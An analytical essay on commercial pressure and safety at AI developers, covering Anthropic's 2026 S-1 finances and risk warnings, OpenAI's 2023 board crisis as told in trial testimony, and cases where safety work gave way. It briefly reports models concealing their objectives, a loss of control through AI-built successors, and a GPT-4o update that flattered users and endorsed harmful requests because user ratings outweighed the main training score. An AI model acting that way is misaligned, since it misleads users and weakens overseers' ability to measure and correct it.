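Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic states that its purpose as a public benefit corporation is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It must also weigh the interests of people its conduct affects.

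Tully (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times that of the same months of 2025. Anthropic also recorded a loss of $80 billion, but most of it came from revaluing notes that convert into shares, which took no cash out of the company. Excluding the revaluation and several other items, such as pay in shares, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.62 billion.

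The company has promised to spend far more than it earns, though press accounts of the total differ:

- Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion with leases of chips.
- Tully counted $630 billion in seven contracts.
- The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion.

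These totals probably differ because they include different contracts. The part that Anthropic cannot cancel is the most useful figure for judging the pressure on a release decision. Tully put this at 70% of the $630 billion, or $441 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so the part it cannot cancel equals more than six years of revenue at that pace.

Reports of what Anthropic already spends on computing also conflict. Kahn gave $12.1 billion for the first half, including $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research on future models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) gives only $8.945 billion for computing and infrastructure. The lower figure fits the other numbers better. Tully reported $5.6 billion of computing costs in the second quarter, which would leave about $3.3 billion for the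 first quarter, when revenue was about $4.7 billion. Kahn's total would leave $6.5 billion for the first quarter, well above revenue, although Tully wrote that revenue had overtaken computing costs by then. Kahn's $9.7 billion may include research costs other than computing. On either account, Anthropic spends much more on computing for future models than on serving present customers.

Customers have made no comparable promise. About 80% of the first half's revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic was direct with investors about the commercial pressure, telling them that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

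Holding back a new model for eight weeks might cost Anthropic very roughly $1.5 billion in sales during the delay. Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter, and its revenue was 45% higher than in the second. The estimate assumes that all of this growth came from new models and that the delay would stop it completely. The lost sales would nearly equal Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the whole first half, and revenue would remain lower than it would otherwise have been for some time afterwards.

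Anthropic could afford that, since it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before it went public. Anthropic (2026) then announced that the offering had closed with the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. With that much money, it wouldn't go bankrupt over a late product, as a startup might. The share price probably creates more pressure than the lost sales. At a valuation of $1.8 trillion, the lower end of what Tully said people expected, a 1% fall would erase $18 billion, twelve times the sales lost in the example.

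### What Anthropic tells investors about danger

Anthropic also tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warnings that highly autonomous systems could take harmful actions at scale, and that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may reduce its ability to measure how well they are aligned. Anthropic also warns that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. If so, insurers could not push a developer to guard against the largest harms the way they push a factory owner to install sprinklers.

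These warnings don't measure the safety stakes. Companies list risks partly so that investors can't later complain that nobody told them, and the warnings are easy to include. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic presents harm to the public only as a possible cost to Anthropic. This isn't surprising in a document meant to inform investors, but it can leave out the part of the harm that Anthropic would never have to pay for.

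The prospectus is also a poor guide to how much profit Anthropic would give up for safety, because the company's duty to balance several interests doesn't specify how much weight each should get. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the political scientist Sarah Kreps said the real test comes when public benefit becomes costly or conflicts with profit. After a close reading, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to accept real costs for safety, and that it would slow its most advanced work only if the whole industry did.

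A company trying to sell shares has reason to sound like a normal business, so Anthropic may be more willing to accept commercial costs than its filing suggests. It did warn in the filing that customers could delay purchases or stay away because of the dispute that followed its refusal to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

### AI that speeds up AI research

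The two stakes seem most closely connected in an internal decision, Anthropic's increasing use of its own models to build their successors. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This doesn't necessarily mean eight times as much progress, but the direction is clear. The final stage of this trend would be *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. Anthropic acknowledges that this might increase the risk of humans losing control.

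Letting models do more of the research may also decide which developer wins commercially. Mowshowitz interprets it as Anthropic's core business plan and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. If that interpretation is right, a decision to give models more of the research affects both much of the company's future revenue and much of the danger it warns about.

A week after the first filing, Anthropic added a passage to its warning, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 translated in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that it had in the past failed to notice promptly that its research had sped up substantially, and that this could happen again. It expected that it may soon reach the level of AI-driven progress that its safety framework treats as a threshold. It had judged that no existing model had passed this threshold, but it was still evaluating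 the underlying data.

Research that speeds up gradually is a serious problem for an internal check. A safety team can object to a release because a release has a date, but research can speed up over months without anyone proposing it at a meeting. By the time measurements show that the company has crossed a threshold, its rivals may have sped up too, and its plans may depend on the new pace.

Anthropic also told investors that it doesn't plan to let its Claude models design frontier models entirely on their own without effective human oversight, and that it was considering a change to its framework to keep people in control. If it sticks to that plan when doing so becomes expensive, this will be a good example of resistance to commercial pressure growing with the danger. The Chinese report also mentions sceptics who think talk of imminent self-improvement helps to sell shares. It may, but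 the company also admitted that it missed an acceleration in its own laboratory, which seems unlikely to attract investors.

### Revenue, capability and risk class across releases

The most direct test of the first part of the critics' claim would compare each model's revenue with its capability and its risk class under the developer's safety framework. Anthropic's figures allow only a crude, company-wide version of this test. Revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. The number of businesses spending more than $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. Its models improved greatly over the same period.

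Quantities that grow quickly almost always correlate with each other, though. Anthropic also hired more people and rented more computers during these months, and its office space might correlate with its revenue just as closely. A better test would compare models that a company sells at the same time, such as a flagship and a cheaper, weaker version. If the cheaper model brings in more money because customers use it for millions of routine tasks, the more dangerous model would not be the one that earns more, even though revenue and danger both rise from year to year.

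Risk classes also don't show differences between models in the same class. Once every flagship has reached OpenAI's "High" class, for example, the class can't explain why one flagship earns more than another, so the comparison would need the underlying test scores.

The slowdown between the second and third quarters, when growth fell from about 150% to 45%, is more informative. Mowshowitz attributes it partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its competitors', and mentions that OpenAI's Astra had impressed people. Others blamed the season. If Mowshowitz is right, revenue depends heavily on how a developer's models compare with its rivals', and not only on what those models can do.

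The safety and commercial stakes of delaying a model can move in opposite directions as a developer's competitive position changes, which complicates the critics' claim that they rise together. A developer that has fallen behind will lose customers quickly if it delays a model, so its commercial stakes are high, but its safety stakes are low if a rival already sells something equally dangerous. If a developer with a clear lead releases a new dangerous capability, it could do great harm because nobody else offers it, while its existing customers have no better product to switch to if it delays. The leader would still give up whatever buyers would have paid for the new capability, which could be a lot.

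### Decisions in which the stakes diverge

The AI skills that could do the most harm seem to differ from those that bring in the most revenue. In the passages that Nolan quotes, Anthropic warns of malware and attacks on infrastructure, and adds that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. Kahn names coding and accounting among the uses that drive Anthropic's sales, but does not name virology. Drug companies also buy AI, so a broad block on biology would lose some customers, though the narrow block that Amodei has in mind probably would not.

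Many lucrative decisions, including those about advertising and pricing, carry little danger of catastrophe. Advertising in a chatbot may invade users' privacy or damage their trust, but ordinary product advertisements do not help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic has been offering businesses lower rates if they sign multi-year deals with minimum payments, and the terms of those deals could affect its revenue more than some model releases do. Such income can also give a developer enough financial security to delay releasing a model that turns out to be dangerous, although the developer may prefer to spend it on building the next model faster.

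A contract to rent computing power raises the commercial stakes of release decisions years before anyone knows their safety stakes. Signing a contract worth tens of billions of dollars does no immediate harm, and the safety team has no model to test yet. But the company must pay even if it later decides to withhold the model it eventually builds. A board that wants to be able to refuse a release in 2029 would therefore benefit from examining the leases its company signs in 2026.

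Decisions with high safety stakes can also bring in little money. One example is how well to protect a model's *weights*, the numbers that encode what it learned in training. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Protecting the weights also slows researchers down, so commercial pressure here makes the developer reluctant to spend on security rather than eager to sell. The developer has a selfish reason to prevent theft, because a competitor could use the stolen model, but that reason covers only its own losses, not the harm a terrorist might do.

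Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download is a similar decision. The developer gives up much of what it could charge for access and can never take the model back. If the model is dangerous, the safety stakes are very large and direct revenue does little to explain the choice, although the company may hope to gain customers or influence in other ways.

### How strong the correlation looks

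The evidence supports a strong correlation between commercial and safety stakes across generations of models. As models have become more capable, revenue and the harm that developers warn about have both grown quickly. The correlation also looks strong for the use of AI in AI research, and probably for skills such as finding software flaws. It is weak or absent in much of the rest of the business, and biology may be an important exception because developers lose so little revenue by refusing the worst requests.

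This partly supports the critics. They don't need the two stakes to rise together in every decision, since a few releases and a few choices about automated research could account for most of the danger. But where the stakes don't rise together, a developer can take some of its most valuable precautions with little commercial loss, so a failure to take them would be hard to blame on how much money is at stake.

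These judgments rest on company totals, court testimony and inference. Developers don't publish revenue by model or their own estimates of what a delay would cost, though they surely make such estimates before an important launch. Now that investors can trade Anthropic's shares, outsiders can at least run an *event study*, which compares a share's return after news with the return expected without it. If Anthropic announced a long delay on safety grounds, the change in its share price would give a rough idea of what investors thought the delay would cost. The safety stakes have no market price, so estimating them would require developers to publish what their safety teams believe about the chance of a disaster with and without the delay.

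## OpenAI's reversal of November 2023 in testimony and documents

The best-documented clash between a frontier developer's board and the people able to punish it took place at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on a Friday. By the following Wednesday, he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

For two years, outsiders knew about the reversal mainly from leaks and interviews. Most of the participants then testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft, in depositions in 2025 and before a jury in Oakland in 2026. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit, and Microsoft of helping them. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, cautions that they are a partial record selected by Musk's side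 to support his claims. The witnesses were also recalling events from two or more years earlier, and several had large financial stakes in OpenAI.

### Why the board dismissed Altman

OpenAI's non-profit board had six members, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other four voted unanimously to dismiss Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who later wrote the essay in The Economist.

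OpenAI's directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Two days later, according to Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, they added that his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. They didn't point to any dangerous model.

Sutskever had set out the case at greater length in a 52-page memo, written at the independent directors' request. In it he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial. By then he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He said in his deposition that he had been waiting until most of the board was no longer obviously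 friendly with Altman.

McCauley agreed in her own deposition that six complaints had contributed to the decision. Heath, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published the relevant passage:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He told the directors that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- He didn't tell them about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the joint board's review.
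- He didn't tell them in advance about the release of ChatGPT.
- He wrongly claimed that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He wrongly claimed that the legal department had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the joint board's review.

Three of these complaints concern the joint safety board, also called the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. Toner later learned that the safety board had approved only one of the three GPT-4 enhancements, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey.

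Microsoft, OpenAI's main commercial partner, put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the joint board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who worked on policy, testified that the model didn't pose a huge risk, but that the company needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful. Microsoft therefore bypassed an internal check when, by Campbell's account, the safety stakes were not huge, which fits poorly with the idea that checks fail mainly when the danger is greatest.

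The GPT-4 Turbo complaint is the least clear. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely claimed a new model did not need the review, according to AI Directory. Sutskever included the GPT-4 Turbo episode in his memo based on what Murati had told him. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he conceded that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters.

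The board had been in dispute over new directors for months and had considered several AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people with commercial startup experience instead, and that he contributed significantly to a deadlock. She also said that in April 2023 Altman and Brockman had tried to remove D'Angelo over a conflict of interest that did not meet the board's definition of one. She believed they wanted an excuse to remove him because he had become a more active director. If she was right, Altman was trying to weaken the board's oversight of him well before the board acted against him.

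Other evidence suggests that safety was not the main issue. Murati supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, yet she testified that her concerns were "completely management related". Altman described ChatGPT as a research preview that used existing technology, and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months. After Altman returned, the law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for the new board. OpenAI's summary of the findings, published in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

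Toner and McCauley, by contrast, link trust to safety. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well they worked (Fortune, 2024). McCauley testified that she had come to doubt whether the non-profit board was really overseeing the business, at a time when she expected the safety stakes to get much higher (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Both accounts can be true, since directors who can't believe what the chief executive tells them about safety reviews have lost trust in him and much of their ability to act as a check.

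### Thursday to Wednesday

On Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, and they told her that night. They had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, pulled the two men's personnel files, or asked Microsoft or any other investor or customer for a view, according to Lopatto's live blog of Toner's testimony at the trial.

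On Friday, Murati called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers resigned by that night. Scott wrote to colleagues over the weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had promised to resign too. McCauley testified that the directors, meanwhile, heard that Altman and Brockman were calling staff to tell them about an "evil coup".

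At 7:42 on Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". By that evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., where Altman and anyone who followed him could work. The lawyers were ready to register it when the state office opened on Monday.

That weekend the board discussed its own alternative, a merger of OpenAI with Anthropic, possibly with Dario Amodei as chief executive. Toner called it an option worth considering among difficult ones. Sutskever was very unhappy about it. He recalled that Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended almost at once.

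On Sunday the directors said they stood by their decision, and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Murati had refused to sign the board's statement. She and Altman exchanged 78 texts between Sunday evening and Monday morning. When he asked whether things were going well or badly, she replied "Sam this is very bad", an exchange that came out at the trial, according to Fortune (2026). Murati also told him that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi". That night, Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

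By Monday morning, staff were signing a letter that threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, three days after he helped dismiss Altman. Murati texted Scott that the board was close to resigning.

On Tuesday, Altman and three Microsoft executives discussed possible new directors by text, while Shear talked to the remaining members of the old board. Late that night (already Wednesday, November 22, on the East Coast), OpenAI announced that Altman would return. The new board consisted of the software entrepreneur Bret Taylor, the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Shear had served for 72 hours and was "deeply pleased" with the result, according to Fortune (2023).

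### The staff letter and the share sale

Counts of the letter's signatures vary because people kept signing. Field reports more than 750 signatures within days, at a company of roughly 770 people.

Many of these people were about to become rich, because OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell shares to investors at a valuation of about $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt. In a text exchange with Altman and Nadella, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying the employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. Divided evenly among 770 people, $25 billion is about $32 million each, though the real holdings were surely very uneven.

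The timing fits the theory that employees with shares will punish a board most readily just before they can sell. But nearly everyone signed, presumably including recent hires with few shares, so money can't easily explain the whole revolt. Many staff were loyal to Altman, and Brockman and Pachocki had resigned before Microsoft publicly offered anyone a job. In their letter, the employees objected to how the board had acted and wrote that it had jeopardised their work. The board had also given them almost no explanation. Some may have signed mainly because their colleagues had.

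Sutskever's conduct is the strongest evidence that money did not decide everything. He held about $4 billion of vested shares, by Heath's account probably more than any other individual, and still voted to dismiss Altman. He testified that he wasn't worried about losing the shares. He said he changed sides because he thought the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called his vote to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary".

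Murati seems to have had a similar fear. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she testified that Altman was "not always" candid with her and had undermined her. Yet she worked hard for his return. On Monday she asked Nadella for a public statement to bring the team together, and told him it was very important not to lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk, who owned xAI. Toner, however, thought Murati was waiting to see who would win and didn't realise that her own support could decide it.

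At one meeting, executives told the directors that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that allowing the collapse could be consistent with the mission. A charity set up to benefit humanity might have to close its own business in some circumstances. But she was telling people that the board, which still hadn't explained its reasons, might sacrifice their jobs and most of their wealth.

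Toner also came under pressure. *One of the two female OpenAI board members* (Robison, 2023) reported that she believed a company lawyer had used an "intimidation" tactic on her. News reports at the time described other investors lobbying for Altman's return, including Thrive Capital, the venture firm leading the share sale. The trial produced much more evidence about Microsoft, which was a defendant, than about these investors. Fortune (2025) reported that investors later insisted to Altman that they never wanted the non-profit board to be able to put their money at risk again.

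### Microsoft's offer

OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in early 2026 that the company had relied on a single provider three years earlier. The messages that GeekWire published contain no threat from Microsoft to cut off OpenAI's access to its servers. Microsoft had little need to make one, because the directors knew that continuing without Altman would mean relying on the computers of a partner that openly supported him.

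Microsoft's hiring offer did more than its servers to change the board's position. Suppose an engineer holds OpenAI shares worth $10 million, half of them unvested, and would much rather work for Altman. Without Microsoft's offer, resigning means giving up $5 million and perhaps being unable to sell the rest for years. The board can reasonably hope that most employees like this will complain but stay. If Microsoft promises to match the full $10 million, the engineer loses nothing by leaving, and the threat to resign becomes believable. The whole team can also move together, so the engineer no longer has to worry about leaving alone.

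Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had calculated the cost of absorbing the OpenAI team at about $25 billion, enough to match the employees' pay and unvested equity. That was nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

According to Luciano-Adams, Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors about how best to pursue the non-profit's mission. She said it made the employees' threats to leave much more credible, and so gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

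Her phrase describes a change in the safety stakes as well as pressure on the board. If the staff had accepted Microsoft's offer, they would presumably have gone on building the same kind of models, but inside a for-profit company over which the non-profit had no control. By Monday, keeping Altman out might have reduced oversight of advanced AI. A threat by staff to leave can therefore sway even a director who cares only about safety, because it makes giving in look like the safer choice.

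Nadella, by contrast, told the jury that a board member should have called Microsoft before the board dismissed Altman, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and strategic partner. He asked the directors for specific reasons but got no clear answers, so he suspected jealousy or miscommunication. He tried to reassure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue. He called the handling of the dismissal "amateur city, as far as I was concerned", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

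By his account, the offer was meant to limit the damage. He feared that OpenAI's staff would leave for Google or xAI or start a new competitor, and said that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing". He also said he wanted to help the board get control of its employees.

Much of this is persuasive. Microsoft had sold its customers products that depended on OpenAI, and OpenAI's directors had given Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, almost no reason to think they were protecting anyone. But the critics' argument doesn't depend on Nadella having acted in bad faith. His job included looking after customers and keeping a valuable team away from competitors, and doing so put him at odds with OpenAI's board.

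### Choosing the new directors

Altman's messages with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, on November 21 are the best evidence about Microsoft's influence on the new board. GeekWire obtained the names of the candidates they discussed from a newly unredacted copy of the exchange. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. He testified that he objected because of their ties to competitors. Scott replied "strong, strong no" on Greene. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024.

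Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella had suggested had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem, and that the board needed enough maturity to make sure OpenAI didn't blow up.

GeekWire described Microsoft's role as close to a "shadow veto". That may be right about Greene and Gordon, whom Microsoft opposed and who did not join the board, but Microsoft didn't choose the first three directors. Altman proposed them, and Summers got a seat even though Smith had called him "too risky". Nadella also testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it.

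Taylor, who became the new chairman, testified that the outgoing board technically appointed its successors. This matters legally, and it gave the old board some influence over the outcome. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman stayed off the board until 2024, and the new directors took on an investigation of the events. The old board probably won at least some of these terms by bargaining. But if it had refused to appoint anyone acceptable to Altman, its members would have kept their seats at a company with hardly any staff.

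Altman's influence over the new board may have mattered more than Microsoft's. McCauley testified that she doubted whether Taylor could make disinterested decisions about Altman, who had previously proposed him as a director. She recalled Taylor mentioning that he and Altman had known each other for a long time. But Sutskever said he had no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence.

Microsoft also pushed for and got an observer seat on OpenAI's board, which let it attend meetings without voting. It gave up the seat in July 2024, citing "significant progress", according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024).

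### What the trial decided

In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let Musk take to trial his claims that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and that Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). On May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted their advisory verdict, as reported in OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court also dismissed the claim against Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026).

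The jurors answered only questions about timing. They never had to decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The cut-off dates for the three claims were in August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022 (The American Bazaar), all more than a year before Altman's dismissal. The jurors could therefore reach their verdict without judging who was right in November 2023, so it is not evidence for or against Microsoft's conduct that week. Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026).

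### Whether this was a safety decision

No director was trying to delay a model, and nobody has estimated how much expected harm depended on whether Altman stayed. The safety stakes could have been large, because a chief executive influences every later release, or small, if Altman's replacement would have faced the same investors and competitors and released much the same models. The commercial stakes are far easier to see, because a share sale valuing OpenAI at $86 billion and the future of Microsoft's $13 billion investment both depended on the outcome.

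The case is weak evidence that commercial and safety stakes rise together, but strong evidence about how much power the board had. Four of McCauley's six complaints concerned safety reviews or safety expertise, and the directors believed they were protecting their ability to supervise. They used their strongest formal power and lost it within five days. If they couldn't replace a chief executive they distrusted, they would probably have struggled to overrule him on a lucrative release, although a delay of a few weeks might have provoked much less resistance.

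To show that checks weaken as the stakes grow, one would need to compare this dispute with a similar one from when OpenAI was worth much less. The same directors would probably have found it easier to remove Altman permanently in 2021, before the staff held shares worth tens of billions of dollars and ChatGPT made him famous. But his fame and the staff's loyalty grew along with the money, so even that comparison would not isolate the effect of the money.

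### Whether a better-prepared board could have won

The board made mistakes that had little to do with money. It gave Murati less than a day to prepare and didn't make sure she would defend the decision. According to Toner, Murati told the directors she would serve as interim chief executive only if they could "legitimize" the dismissal, which Toner thought only Murati could do. Since Murati had supplied much of the evidence, a frank statement from her to the staff on Friday might have changed what followed. She made no such statement, and the board gave the staff no details either.

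Sutskever testified that the process was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo named people who could confirm parts of it, but he didn't know of any director who had spoken to them. He had also expected employees not to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal. The guess in the Harvard chapter that the directors misjudged their staff seems right, at least in his case.

Better preparation would have carried risks too. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Two weeks of interviews would have produced stronger evidence but probably also alerted Altman, who still had a vote on the board and many allies in the company. The directors could have told Microsoft a few days earlier, but Nadella might then have backed Altman sooner.

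The board would have had a much better chance, and might well have won, if it had published an explanation, had a permanent successor ready to start, secured Murati's public support and promised to complete the share sale. Its poor use of its powers weakens Toner and McCauley's argument that the episode proves even the best form of self-governance fails. But the design is still fragile if it works only when directors avoid clumsy mistakes, because directors at a powerful company will sometimes make them.

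### How much Microsoft's offer mattered

The revolt began before Microsoft made a public offer. Senior people had already resigned, and Scott's email suggests that many more meant to. Altman could also have raised money for a new company, and rivals were keen to recruit, so OpenAI might well have lost many of its best researchers even without Microsoft's offer.

But a board with a new chief executive might survive losing many researchers over several months rather than almost everyone in a week, especially if those who left had to give up unvested shares and scattered among several employers. Microsoft proposed to remove both obstacles. The employees named its new subsidiary in their letter, and Toner testified that the offer greatly strengthened their threat to leave. She was well placed to know what moved the board, but she also had some reason to emphasise outside pressure over the board's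 own errors.

The order of events doesn't settle the question. Sutskever signed the letter within hours of Nadella's announcement, but he said he did so because OpenAI would likely be destroyed, and he could have concluded that from the resignations alone. Nobody moved to Microsoft, so the company never had to show that it would pay $25 billion.

Altman would probably have had a good chance of returning even without Microsoft's offer, because the directors had handled the staff so badly. Microsoft made his return much faster and more certain. By Monday it had left the directors with almost no way to resist his return, and they probably lost much of their say over who would succeed them as a result.

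## Cases in which safety work or commitments gave way

The struggle over Altman was about who would run OpenAI. Developers more often have to decide how long to test a model, how much computing power to give safety researchers, whether to ship an update and what to promise in a policy. In four such decisions, three at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, safety work or a safety commitment gave way. Outsiders know about the four because someone complained or something went visibly wrong, so these cases can show how checks fail but not how often.

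### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and speech, on May 13, 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that safety staff had squeezed their tests for catastrophic risks into a single week so the company could meet that date. The tests covered, among other things, whether the model gave people real help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

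In hindsight, the safety stakes were probably small. In a report that August, OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion and a low risk in the other categories. OpenAI's safety framework allowed it to release medium-risk models, so a longer test would probably have led to the same decision. But the executives didn't know that when they chose the release date.

The commercial stakes were also modest, because OpenAI would mostly have lost publicity by delaying a week or two. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which began on May 14.

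Some safety staff told the Post anonymously that they had felt pressure to hurry. One complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but wasn't the best way to do them.

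The evidence that commercial considerations set the timetable is fairly good, because the date was set first and the tests had to fit it. But the executives seem to have wanted to upstage a rival, and they might have wanted to do that even without investors.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led it. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the next four years.

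The safety stakes are very hard to estimate, because the research might have failed, or might have helped every developer in the world. The commercial stakes are clearer, because chips were scarce and any chip the team used could not train the next product or serve ChatGPT's customers. Still, the promise covered only computing power that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so it took up a smaller share of the company's total as that total grew. If the total tripled after mid-2023, the promised amount would be less than 7% of it.

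In May 2024, Fortune, citing anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team had never come close to receiving the 20% of computing power it was promised, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups.

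Commercial pressure explains this case better than it explains the GPT-4o testing, because product teams and safety researchers wanted the same chips, and Leike was well placed to see who got them. But Sutskever, the team's leader and most powerful supporter, had just tried to remove the chief executive and had then left the board. The team might have done badly in a budget dispute even without commercial pressure.

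### The update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT *sycophantic*: it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also fuelled people's anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* includes an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

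About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki of OpenAI's first statement. Nobody knows how many of them the update harmed. If it seriously harmed one in 100,000, that would be 5,000 people, so the safety stakes could have been considerable even though the model couldn't do anything dramatic.

The commercial stakes look small. OpenAI didn't announce the change in advance because it expected the change to be very subtle, and it could probably have kept the old version for another month with little commercial harm.

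Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to new models at length and judge how they behave, said this one "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. The model did well on the standard tests and in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings and usage. The New York Times later reported that these users were also more likely to come back every day. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users.

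OpenAI had also used such signals to train the model. During training, the model writes answers, and a set of scores determines which kinds it will give more often. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this helped weaken the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example, a frank answer gets 8 points on the main score and 4 from users, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. The frank answer wins on the main score alone, but the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6 if the two scores count equally. The flattering answer wins whenever the users' score has more than two-sevenths of the weight, even if nobody at the company wants a flattering model.

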